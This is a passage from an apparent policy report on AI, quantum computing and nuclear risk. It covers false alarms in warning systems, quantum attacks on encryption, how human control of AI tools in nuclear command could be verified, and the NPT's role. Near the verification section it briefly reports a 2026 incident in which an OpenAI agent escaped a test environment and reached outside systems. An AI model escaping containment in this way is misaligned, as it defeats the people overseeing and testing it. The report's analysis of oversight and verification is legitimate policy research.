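| Ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
| A crisis, in which the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Starting figures, with a second independent sensor of the same quality also raising an alarm | 91% |

A second sensor helps so much because two independent systems would rarely raise a false alarm on the same day. But if one AI program processes the data from both and misreads both in the same way, the second sensor adds nothing and the figure falls back to 1 per cent. In this example, keeping the sensors independent helps far more than making one of them ten times less prone to false alarms.

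A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis. The warning system is just as accurate as before, but leaders have good reason to take its alarms seriously, including the false ones.

Excessive trust could cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose the people in charge would wrongly believe one in 100 false alarms from the old system, and a new system produces a tenth as many. They would make fewer mistakes overall unless they came to believe at least one in ten. That tenfold increase would be large compared with the difference in the West Point study, where civilians were only about twice as likely as cadets to follow wrong advice. Nobody has measured how much trust grows as a warning system improves, but a smaller increase would still reduce the benefit. If they believed one in 50 false alarms, mistakes would fall by a factor of five instead of ten.

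### What would settle the question

Guterres's warning is plausible, but no study has shown that AI has already made nuclear use more likely. The case for concern is strongest where a single program shapes several sources of information at once, or where leaders in a hurry ask a language model for options. It is weakest where AI adds a check to a system that already works. The net effect probably depends more on how governments install the software than on how capable it is.

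Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying whether the model has an assigned goal and whether it picks from a list of moves. This should show how much of the escalation comes from the game's setup. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the questions they gave the models. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether recommending a nuclear threat in a fifth of answers is unusually aggressive.

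A more useful experiment would combine the two lines of research. Experienced officers would work through simulated missile warnings under realistic time limits. Some groups would get advice from an AI system that was nearly always right, some from a less reliable one, and some would work without AI for comparison. The researchers could count how often each group believed a false alarm, missed a real attack or chose an unnecessarily aggressive option.

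According to Kahn and colleagues, the United States used an AI system called Maven extensively to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. If Maven's records show when officers rejected its recommendations and who turned out to be right, they would be better evidence than any survey. But they would cover only conventional war, where commanders make many decisions and can learn from their mistakes.

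The most valuable figures on nuclear warning itself would be the number of false alarms before and after each software change, and how far up the chain of command those alarms went. Governments could publish yearly totals without describing their sensors, though they might fear that an enemy could use even a total to judge how easy the system is to fool.

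## Does quantum computing worsen the nuclear threat?

Guterres mentioned quantum computing alongside AI, but researchers have much less to test. They can put a language model through a simulated crisis today, whereas no publicly known quantum computer can break the encryption that armed forces use. Guterres probably meant that a future machine might let an enemy read or forge military messages. That would endanger some secrets and equipment, but probably not launch orders. Quantum sensors, a separate technology, might one day help find missile submarines, although the physics makes that hard. In the last weeks of 2026, AI turned out to be the more urgent threat to encryption.

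### Qubits and errors

The basic unit of a quantum computer is a qubit, which can be an atom or a tiny superconducting circuit. A qubit can hold a blend of 0 and 1, but reading it gives one or the other and destroys the blend. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control also disturb it. Designers often assume that one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. At that rate, a calculation of 10,000 operations would finish without an error about once in 22,000 attempts, and breaking modern encryption takes billions of operations.

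Quantum error correction spreads one unit of information over many physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits to find where errors have occurred without revealing the information. Adding more qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if physical errors are rare enough; otherwise, the extra qubits just add more errors.

*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that breaking today's public-key encryption would take one to a few thousand logical qubits, or hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones. Specialists call a machine that could do this a cryptographically relevant quantum computer.

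### How Shor's algorithm works

With symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. Public-key encryption lets two parties agree on a key without having met, and it lets anyone check a digital signature. The best-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In RSA-2048, the product has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. The best known attack with an ordinary computer would take about 2¹¹² operations, far more than is feasible.

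In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to turn factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. It works like this for the number 15:

1. Pick a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again. They repeat every four steps, so the period is 4.
3. Go half a period along. The second remainder is 4.
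4. Subtract 1 and add 1, which gives 3 and 5. These are the factors of 15. (With larger numbers, one more step is necessary: finding the largest number that each result shares with the original.)

This works because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. Since 7⁴ − 1 equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), the factors of 15 must be somewhere in those two brackets. If a starting number gives an odd period or a useless answer, you pick another.

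Only the second step is hard. For RSA-2048, the period can have hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer could never list the remainders until they repeated. A quantum computer can prepare a blend of a vast number of powers and calculate all their remainders in one pass. Reading the result at that point would give one random remainder, which is useless. So the machine first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the possible outcomes interfere like waves. Outcomes that fit the period reinforce each other, and the rest mostly cancel out. An ordinary computer can then work out the period from the measured number.

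The mathematics of Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for breaking RSA encryption, is settled. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checkable proof, developed with AI agents, of the steps from period finding to a factor of an RSA-2048 number. A closely related algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative to RSA.

### Why symmetric keys hold up better

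A good symmetric key has no such pattern, so an attacker has to search for the key. An ordinary computer might have to try all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of a 256-bit key. A quantum method that Lov Grover published in 1996 needs about the square root of that many steps, or 2¹²⁸, which leaves the key roughly as strong as a 128-bit key is today.

At a billion steps a second, that search would take around 10²² years. Splitting it among many machines helps little, because each machine has to run its steps one after another. A million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner.

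However, many networks use public-key encryption to agree on the symmetric key at the start of each conversation. An attacker who breaks that exchange gets the key without having to search for it. Armed forces avoid this problem if they deliver keys by hand or by another secure route.

### The shrinking machine

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million noisy qubits. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error in 1,000 operations. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney lowered the estimate to below a million. The new method needs 1,399 logical qubits instead of about 6,190, but it takes longer. The twentyfold reduction came from better algorithms and error correction rather than better hardware.

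The 2026 estimates are lower still, but most assume hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) raises doubts about one design, Pinnacle, in which each qubit connects to ten others. Such a machine might be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes qubits made of individual atoms that lasers can move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes superconducting qubits designed so that accidental swaps of 0 and 1, one of the two main kinds of error, almost never happen.

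| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Movable atoms, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits, faster version | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

The 23,000 figure leaves out accidental swaps, and including them raises it to about 45,000. The 10,000 atoms in the other paper's title are enough only to break elliptic-curve encryption. Breaking RSA-2048 would take 11,000 to 14,000 atoms and about a hundred times as long, so if the elliptic-curve attack took four days, the RSA attack would take more than a year.

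Existing machines are well short of this. According to the same paper, by March 2026 physicists had trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but had done error-corrected processing on no more than 500. Trapping atoms is much easier than computing with them for 97 days without a fatal error. Still, the 102,000 atoms needed are about 200 times that 500, whereas the 2019 estimate was 40,000 times 500. The gap has closed so quickly that a forecast based on the 2019 figure would be badly out of date.

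### The December warnings

The usual plan is to replace RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that Shor's algorithm cannot solve. The main American standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding particular points in such a grid is hard even for a quantum computer.

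On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-assisted results that weaken the theory behind the standards. A group of cryptographers reviewed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack that needs far fewer additional operations than expected as one part of the lattice gets bigger. But at the sizes in use, the attack is far worse than older ones, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions. CIRG expects the attack to improve and does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It advises governments and companies to keep switching to them, because a much smaller quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves.

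Two days later, the NSA (2026), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the warning to the lattice results. But on 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the two were unrelated. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

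Nobody has named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and that the US standards agency has given no technical information. The weaknesses are probably in public-key methods, since the recommended remedy replaces them. The NSA listed the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which suggests that exploiting them might not require a quantum computer, though neither the NSA nor the companies have said so.

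If that is right, Guterres's two technologies are connected in a way his speech did not mention. Governments had planned to replace old encryption before quantum computers could break it, and AI may leave them less time. The companies also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. A rival that found the same weaknesses would have good reason to keep them secret and use them.

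### Launch orders and military secrets

The US government does not publish which encryption protects its launch orders, but what is known of the procedure is fairly reassuring. Missile crews check the codes in a message against codes already in their safe, as Knight-Boyle described. These codes work like a shared secret delivered in advance, which Shor's algorithm would not help anyone guess. An attacker who broke the encryption around the message would still need both valid codes to put in it and the codes that unlock the missiles.

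Doubt about whether orders are genuine is a more plausible problem than a forged launch order. Suppose a government learns that its rival can break some encryption, but not which of its own links are exposed. It might stop trusting orders sent over those links, or worry that its submarine crews will not trust them. It could respond by giving local commanders advance authority to fire, which would make an unauthorised launch easier.

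Equipment is more exposed than launch codes. Radios, radars and computers use public-key signatures to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker with the manufacturer's secret signing key could make a malicious update look genuine and use it to corrupt a warning sensor without touching the launch system. The NSA warns that the signature checks built into some hardware are difficult or impossible to change later. An earlier notice from October calls this danger "trust now, exploit later".

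Signing keys would also be good targets for a slow quantum computer. A machine that took 97 days per key could break fewer than four a year. Many networks create a new key for every conversation, so an attacker would need a separate run for each one they had recorded. But a signing key may stay in use for years, and breaking it once would let the attacker forge any number of signatures.

Adversaries are already recording messages to decrypt later, according to the NSA's October notice (2026). A launch order from 2026 would be worthless in 2040, but details of a warhead's design, a submarine's noise or a radar's blind spots could still be useful. If a secret has to last 20 years and its network gets new encryption in 2030, the last message sent under the old encryption needs protection until 2050, and the new encryption won't protect messages that a rival has already copied.

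It is less clear that reading a rival's secrets makes nuclear war more likely. The rival's messages could calm a crisis if they showed that it was not preparing to attack, but they could tempt a government to strike first if they revealed where mobile missiles were hidden. Spies have produced both kinds of information for decades, so a quantum computer would add to an existing problem.

### The timetable for replacing encryption

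In June 2026 Trump signed two executive orders on quantum computing. Kelley (2026) reported in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* that one starts a national effort to build a useful machine and the other sets deadlines for protecting the government against such machines. The second order moved the federal deadline for the switch to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto.

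From 2027, all new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant encryption, and by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot. American law counts systems used to command military forces as national security systems, so these dates should apply to nuclear command, although neither NSA notice mentions it. *Unraveling the Pentagon's quantum problem* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that defence agencies had five years to comply with the June order, which would put the deadline closer to 2031.

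Nuclear equipment often stays in service for decades, so whatever the United States installs now may have to outlast the current standards. The lattice results show that those standards could weaken too. CIRG recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. This advice is much harder to follow on a submarine than on a website.

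These dates are all American. If one nuclear-armed state replaces its encryption long before another, the slower state may fear that its rival can read its messages while the rival's own stay secret.

### Sensors and submarines

Quantum sensors do not need a quantum computer. The sensitivity to stray fields that makes qubits unreliable also makes atoms good measuring instruments. Militaries are interested in using quantum sensors to find the missile submarines that countries rely on for retaliation. Navies hunt these submarines mainly by sound, so a sensor that could detect them some other way would make even a very quiet submarine vulnerable.

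A magnetometer can detect a submarine by the small distortion its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft have carried magnetometers since the Second World War, but they work only at short range because the distortion fades with the cube of the distance. A sensor has to be a thousand times more sensitive to detect a submarine ten times as far away. For example, if a submarine changed the Earth's field of roughly 50,000 nanotesla by one nanotesla at 300 metres, the change would be a thousandth of a nanotesla at 3 kilometres and a millionth at 30.

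The best laboratory instruments can measure magnetic field changes as small as a millionth of a nanotesla, but they do so behind heavy shielding. At sea, waves, rocks on the seabed, solar activity and the aircraft itself all disturb the field by far more than that. Unless this noise is removed, extra sensitivity mostly measures it more precisely. Using several sensors and subtracting what their readings have in common removes some of the noise, and AI might remove more.

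The problem is worse for gravity sensors. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so a distant sensor has almost no extra mass to detect. The uneven distribution of weight inside the hull still has a slight effect. If an 18,000-tonne submarine's centre of mass were half a metre from that of the water it displaced, the offset would change gravity 100 metres away by about one part in ten billion. The motion of a ship or aircraft subjects its instruments to vastly larger accelerations.

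Even a much better magnetometer would leave a lot of ocean to search. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour with a 3-kilometre detection range would take two weeks to cover a million square kilometres, while a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour could travel 3,000 kilometres. Fifty aircraft could cover the same area in about seven hours, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time and track them all until it attacked. Seabed sensors in narrow straits or near naval bases seem more plausible, because submarines have to pass close by. Other forces would then have to follow each submarine out to sea.

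Countries with few submarines at sea are the most vulnerable to better tracking. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons and normally has one on patrol. If a rival had a 50% chance of tracking any given submarine, it would have the same chance of disarming a country with one at sea, but only a 1 in 256 chance against a country with eight. This assumes the chances are independent. A tracking method that worked everywhere would put the larger fleet at greater risk than this calculation suggests.

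Quantum sensors could also help submarines hide. Accurate quantum motion sensors would let submarines navigate for longer without coming near the surface to correct their position by satellite. This seems easier than detecting submarines, because the sensor measures its own vessel's motion rather than a faint signal from kilometres away.

### Weapon design

Quantum computers should eventually be good at simulating materials, such as plutonium, whose behaviour depends on complicated interactions between electrons. Weapons laboratories might use them to predict how warheads age, which could reduce the pressure to resume testing or help a laboratory design a new warhead. But much of the work in simulating a nuclear explosion is calculating how matter and radiation flow, and quantum computers have no proven advantage of comparable importance for that. A country seeking its first bomb would not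 need a quantum computer, since the United States built its first in 1945 with very little computing power.

The same machines could probably break codes. The cat-qubit design borrows components from an earlier estimate for simulating a molecule important in chemistry. A government could therefore fund a large quantum computer for ordinary science and end up with one that threatens encryption.

### How close each danger is

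| Possible danger | How close it is | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| AI-found weaknesses in older encryption | Near, but nobody outside a small group can judge how serious | Publication of the affected algorithms, or a working attack |
| Decrypting recorded messages with a quantum computer | Distant, though rivals are already recording | About a thousand logical qubits running reliably for days |
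| Forging software updates with a quantum computer | Distant, but old hardware may still be in use by then | The same machine, or proof that agencies have replaced the hardware |
| Forging a launch order | Speculative | Evidence that launch codes rely on public-key encryption |
| Finding submarines in the open ocean | Speculative | Repeated detections from moving aircraft at several kilometres |
| Designing new weapons | Distant, and probably minor | A quantum simulation that changes a real design decision |

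There may be some warning before a quantum computer can break RSA-2048. The cat-qubit paper proposes an easier test, a related 512-bit problem that it estimates would take about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes. A public demonstration of this would show that the remaining obstacles were mostly a matter of size. But a government that succeeded first might not announce it, and other countries would have to decide how much to trust their old encryption without knowing that it had.

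## What human control would require, and whether it can be checked

A government would find it hard to tell whether a rival was keeping a promise of human control, just as it may not know whether the rival can read its messages. It cannot see the rival's software. It may not even know what the promise covers, because governments and the UN have used similar phrases for very different things.

### What each wording covers

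Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how early-warning systems present information. If 40 sensor reports reached a warning centre at once, an AI tool could rank them with the likeliest missiles at the top. The tool would not recommend a response or launch anything. But if the crew had two minutes and needed 15 seconds to read each report, it could read only eight, so the ranking would in effect determine which 32 went unread.

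| Text | What people must control | Does it cover the ranking tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US, UK and France, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" that decision | Probably, if ranking is "critical" |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Yes, if the warning centre is part of them |
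| Guterres, April 2026 | The "use" of nuclear weapons | Unclear |

The ranking doesn't matter under the US-Chinese wording as long as a leader makes the final choice. The 2022 paper seems to cover the ranking, but a government could call using the tool a convenience rather than a critical action. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), no state has fully spelled out which actions are critical.

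The UN General Assembly's resolution is broader, but what it covers depends on what each country counts as nuclear command. Su and colleagues report that the American definition includes monitoring the situation, while in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. The resolution would clearly cover an American warning centre but might not cover a Chinese one. In either country, it could fail to cover a tool in an ordinary intelligence office, even if the tool's output reached the warning crew.

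*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends either banning AI advice on nuclear strategy or limiting it in precise technical terms. Such a rule would cover a program that suggests strikes but might not cover one that only sorts warnings.

Other official statements are no clearer. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China went back to referring to human control over "relevant weapon systems", without specifying nuclear ones (SIPRI, 2026). In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet well enough understood. That objection could cease to apply as understanding improves.

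### What control of the tool would involve

Diplomats have discussed human control of autonomous conventional weapons since 2014, and some of that work carries over. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report on what states consider necessary. Operators should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to use it lawfully. They should also be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks, change its mission and switch it off. For the ranking tool, that might mean that the crew:

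- can open the full, unranked list and see which sensor produced each report;
- knows how often the ranking was wrong in tests, and in what conditions;
- has enough time, or enough people, to read reports from the bottom of the list;
- can switch the tool off and still do the job.

A commander could test this by comparing the crew's results in an exercise with the tool on and off. If the crew could not cope without the tool, their power to overrule its ranking would mean little. So human control can be defined quite precisely for one tool in one place.

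Every tool would need its own list of requirements for human control. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore proposes two tiers: a general principle that all nuclear-armed states would accept, and specific limits for each kind of system, which governments could update as the technology changes.

Governments have resisted this level of detail even for conventional weapons. Russia called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", and Britain said involvement should vary with the circumstances. The United States prefers to speak of human judgement, although it sets a stricter standard for nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that some officials from non-nuclear states feared the principle would legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons, and that this concern led the United States to drop it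 from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

### Missiles and software

New START dealt with objects that inspectors could find and look at. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how inspectors confirmed that a silo was empty. They checked its coordinates by satellite navigation, the host opened the door, and they looked in from a distance. Removing a missile takes at least several hours, so the host had little chance to change a silo's contents after inspectors had chosen it.

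An operator can replace a program in minutes and restore it after inspectors leave. SIPRI points out that AI does not necessarily change a weapon system's physical appearance or behaviour. It is even harder to establish how much the software influenced a decision, at what stage, and what people did. SIPRI concludes that the access needed to check nuclear systems is "practically impossible, even in cooperative regimes".

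Even with full access, inspectors would have to examine the program, its settings, its training data and every connection to it. They would then have to judge whether officers question its output or approve all of it, which they could not determine from the code.

Secrecy also makes human control harder to check. Even a government that keeps its promise has a good reason to refuse an inspection, because the inspection could show an enemy how to fool the AI tool. A rival therefore cannot tell from a refusal whether the government is cheating. According to the Observer Research Foundation, non-nuclear states argue that this difficulty of checking adds to mistrust between nuclear-armed states.

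Some researchers are more hopeful about verifying limits on AI in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Baker's argument that verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware such as chips. This makes sense for a rule on training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips. But a tool that ranks 40 warnings could probably run on a few ordinary servers, which any command centre would have anyway, so inspecting hardware would be unlikely to reveal it.

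### Partial checks

Publishing doctrine would be the easiest step. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US nonprofit, suggests that nuclear powers publicly define their AI terms and state their doctrines on AI and nuclear weapons. A definition could at least make clear whether the promise covered the ranking tool. It would not prove compliance, but a country's own officers and legislators could hold the government to the published definition.

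SIPRI proposes that allies such as Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States first agree on how to test AI for particular military uses, including through simulated attacks. Later, countries could exchange test results and set up joint centres to deal with AI incidents. Starting with allies is easiest, but they need the least reassurance. If a government told a rival that one of its tools had mistaken sunlight for missiles, that information would help an attacker until engineers fixed the fault. Governments could report such faults only after fixing them, or disclose only the type of failure and whether a person caught it.

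Two governments could avoid exposing real data by building a mock warning centre with invented sensors, where they could show each other how a crew questions an AI tool's output or works without the tool. The Arms Control Association's Firebreaks project plans a simpler exercise. It will test proposed safeguards in tabletop games about the American system, then ask experts whether those safeguards would suit other countries. Such demonstrations can show that a safeguard works, but not that a government uses it in its real systems.

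Patton and Podvig try to close this gap for missiles with what they call demonstrative verification, in which a state proves its own compliance without inspectors. In their example, a country promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos:

1. It publishes the locations of all 300 silos and makes a secret list of 200 that it says are empty.
2. It publishes a hash of each entry on the secret list. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Outsiders cannot work out the silo from the hash, but the country cannot change the entry later without being caught.
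3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, picks two entries. The country reveals both silos, and another draw picks one of them.
4. The country opens that silo for commercial satellites to photograph.

If 50 of the 200 silos actually held missiles, each demonstration would have a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, and the chance over two years would be about two in three. A cleverer cheat would fill the list by entering 50 empty silos twice. Revealing two entries at a time is meant to deter this, but each reveal would have only about a one-in-400 chance of showing a matching pair.

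Hashes can also help verify software, but only partly. A government could publish the hash of its approved ranking program and later show experts a program that matched it. This would prove that the file had not changed, but not that the warning centre was running it, or that it was running nothing else. Software is harder to check than a silo, which has a known location and room for only one missile, because a program can be anywhere.

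Kimball proposes physically separating AI tools from launch authority and recommends José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), from *Arms Control Today*, for further discussion. This separation may be the most promising thing to inspect. Inspectors could trace cables and look for radio links without reading any code. Where data has to flow between networks, they could check for a device that physically restricts it to one direction.

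A physical gap is also harder for software to get around. In the European Leadership Network's article on the Rome declaration, Gryazin cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. Gryazin argues that the incident shows why assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, but does not claim that such an agent could break into nuclear command.

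To check separation, inspectors would still have to enter places that governments guard closely, and they could miss a hidden link. Separation also does nothing about the ranking tool.

Kimball's proposed expert group could compare governments' reports over several years and ask about contradictions. If a government reported that people review every warning, then in its next report described a system handling far more warnings with the same staff, the group could ask whether people still reviewed them all. It would still depend on what governments chose to tell it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every January since 1992, so even bitter rivals can keep up a modest exchange of information. But a list of buildings is much easier to check by satellite than a description of software.

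Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. They think the ban might have to cover all vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that governments could not evade it by calling a vehicle conventional. A simpler rule against putting nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for the vehicle and its warhead instead of judging how its software makes decisions. However, this rule would require Russia to give up Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone it is reportedly developing.

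### Is an unverifiable rule worth having?

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a vast biological weapons programme. The countries that complied were at a disadvantage, and the treaty may have made them less suspicious.

Hotlines, which supporters of unverified rules can cite, are a poor precedent for a limit on software because each side can tell whether the other answers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Su and colleagues suggest similar links for AI incidents, perhaps between India and Pakistan. The US-Soviet agreement of 1972 on avoiding incidents at sea is a poor precedent for the same reason, since each navy could watch the other's ships.

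In a closer precedent, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised in January 1994 to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. The targets were data in computers, so neither side could verify that the other had changed them, and either could restore them within minutes. The promise did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. But the United States set its land-based missiles to aim at the open ocean, so an accidental launch would have been much less likely to kill anyone, whether or not Russia believed the targets had been changed.

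The parallel pledges of 1991 and 1992 to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships had no inspections either. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States kept its pledge, because its military planning and purchasing are fairly open. They think Russia probably did too, but are much less confident. A promise about AI would also be harder to check for some countries than others, because outsiders can learn something about American systems from budgets and congressional hearings, but much less about Chinese or Russian ones.

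An unverified rule is therefore most useful where a government has its own reasons to obey it. No leader wants a software fault to start a war, so a ban on letting AI launch weapons could hold without inspections. But the ban might also change little. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found their promise easy to make because neither would have considered giving the decision to a machine.

The ranking tool is different because it might give a country faster and more accurate warning. A government that suspected its rival of using one would be tempted to use one too, even if it had promised not to. A ban on such tools would probably fail without verification. A rule requiring crews to be able to work without them is more likely to succeed, since a government would want that ability anyway in case an enemy corrupted the software.

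### A trial between rivals

A successful trial by two rivals, such as the United States and China, would be the best evidence that anyone can check such rules. The visits to nuclear sites that Washington proposed to Beijing in 2026 might give them an opportunity to hold one, though the trial could take place in a mock command centre.

The host would set up the centre 20 times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include a hidden connection between an AI tool and the launch system. The visitors would inspect each setup and say whether there was a connection. Guessing would give them about ten right answers, so 18 would be strong evidence that the method works. The host's specialists would then try to attack the system using only what the visitors had seen. If they succeeded, no government would allow the same inspection of a real command centre.

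This would test only whether inspectors can confirm separation. For the ranking tool, the inspectors would have to watch the host's crew do an exercise with the tool on and then off. They would also need a way to tell whether the crews in real warning centres were as well trained as the one they had watched.

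## Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty the right place for rules on AI?

Two willing governments could run a trial of inspections, but Guterres asked all 191 parties to the NPT to address new technologies through the treaty itself. Costa Rica had made almost the same request, also naming AI and quantum computing, in April 2025 at the last preparatory meeting before the conference. The NPT is a good place to ask the five nuclear-weapon states what they are doing with AI, but it is poorly suited to writing detailed rules for them.

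### The case for the treaty

Unlike the UN General Assembly, the NPT rests on a bargain, made in 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate disarmament. At a Review Conference, Indonesia can question Russia or the United States about its command systems as a party to that bargain. Supporters of using the NPT usually cite its membership first, since nearly every state belongs and the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes all attend its meetings. The General Assembly has the broader membership, however, because it includes all nine nuclear-armed states.

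That promise is Article VI, the duty to negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It is doubtful whether this duty covers AI. Brazil said in 2025 that putting AI into nuclear command could fuel the expansion of existing arsenals, and if so, a limit on AI would help to slow an arms race. But *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), a working paper for the same preparatory meeting from the Stockholm Initiative, a group of 14 states that proposes steps towards disarmament, says that managing new technologies is "not a direct implementation of article VI", though it can play a supporting role. This seems right, because a rule on software leaves the number of warheads unchanged. This reading also protects the non-nuclear states, because if human control counted as disarmament, the five nuclear states could claim to be meeting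 their duty without dismantling anything.

The 14 members include Canada, Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Switzerland. They made several requests of the nuclear-weapon states:

- commit, or recommit, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- promise not to attack or interfere with other states' nuclear command systems;
- discuss with each other and with non-nuclear states how new technologies affect those systems, and agree on a common framework for reducing the risks;
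- report regularly on what they are doing about those risks;
- carry out fail-safe reviews if they have not yet done so.

They also asked all parties to explore how AI, satellites and digital tools could help verify disarmament. The paper does not mention quantum computing.

The promise not to interfere is the most original item, and it would reduce a danger that human control does not address. It would also be very hard to keep. Intelligence services break into foreign networks to read them, and the same access would let them disable those networks later. A government that found an intruder in its warning system could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to spy on the system or disable it.

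The 14 were divided seven months later, when the General Assembly voted on Resolution 80/23. Kazakhstan was a sponsor, Switzerland voted in favour, Japan abstained and Argentina voted against.

Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) argue in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, that the parties talk too much about the dangers of AI and too little about its civilian uses. They think discussing both could move the treaty past debates that have been stuck for years. They wanted the United States, Britain and France to form a coalition with the Vienna Group of Ten, a mostly Western group that works on non-proliferation and nuclear energy. The coalition would call for technical talks on AI at the conference and set up a centre to train nuclear plant operators in developing countries. The training might well be popular, but a coalition without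 Russia and China was unlikely to settle the disputes that divide the parties.

### The case against

The treaty's text does not mention command systems, but Review Conferences have gone beyond the text before, which weakens this objection. In the 2010 Action Plan, the parties called on the five nuclear-weapon states to work together to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear use, which depends largely on how they run their command systems. A sentence on AI would have extended that call.

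A more serious problem is that rules made under the NPT would leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. These four own only about 4 per cent of the world's warheads, but India and Pakistan fought each other in May 2025. An NPT document is also a bad way to approach them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, explained in UNifeed's *UN / NON-PROLIFERATION NUCLEAR WEAPONS* (2026) that such documents have named India, Israel and Pakistan and called on them to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, so India would find the rule on AI in the same text as a call to give up its arsenal.

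The need for consensus is another obstacle. The 2026 conference showed that a determined government can get a paragraph removed, and that a paragraph nobody opposes can still fail because the parties adopt the whole document or nothing. Even if Russia had accepted the language on human control, it would have been lost in the argument over Iran. Amending the treaty would avoid that problem but would need the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, and the parties have never amended it.

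China had already objected to similar language at the 2025 preparatory meeting. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, reports that a draft there called for "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, a phrase China said was "poorly defined". The revised draft dropped "meaningful" and referred to control over decisions to use the weapons, much as Viet's second draft did in May 2026. The 2025 meeting did not adopt its recommendations either.

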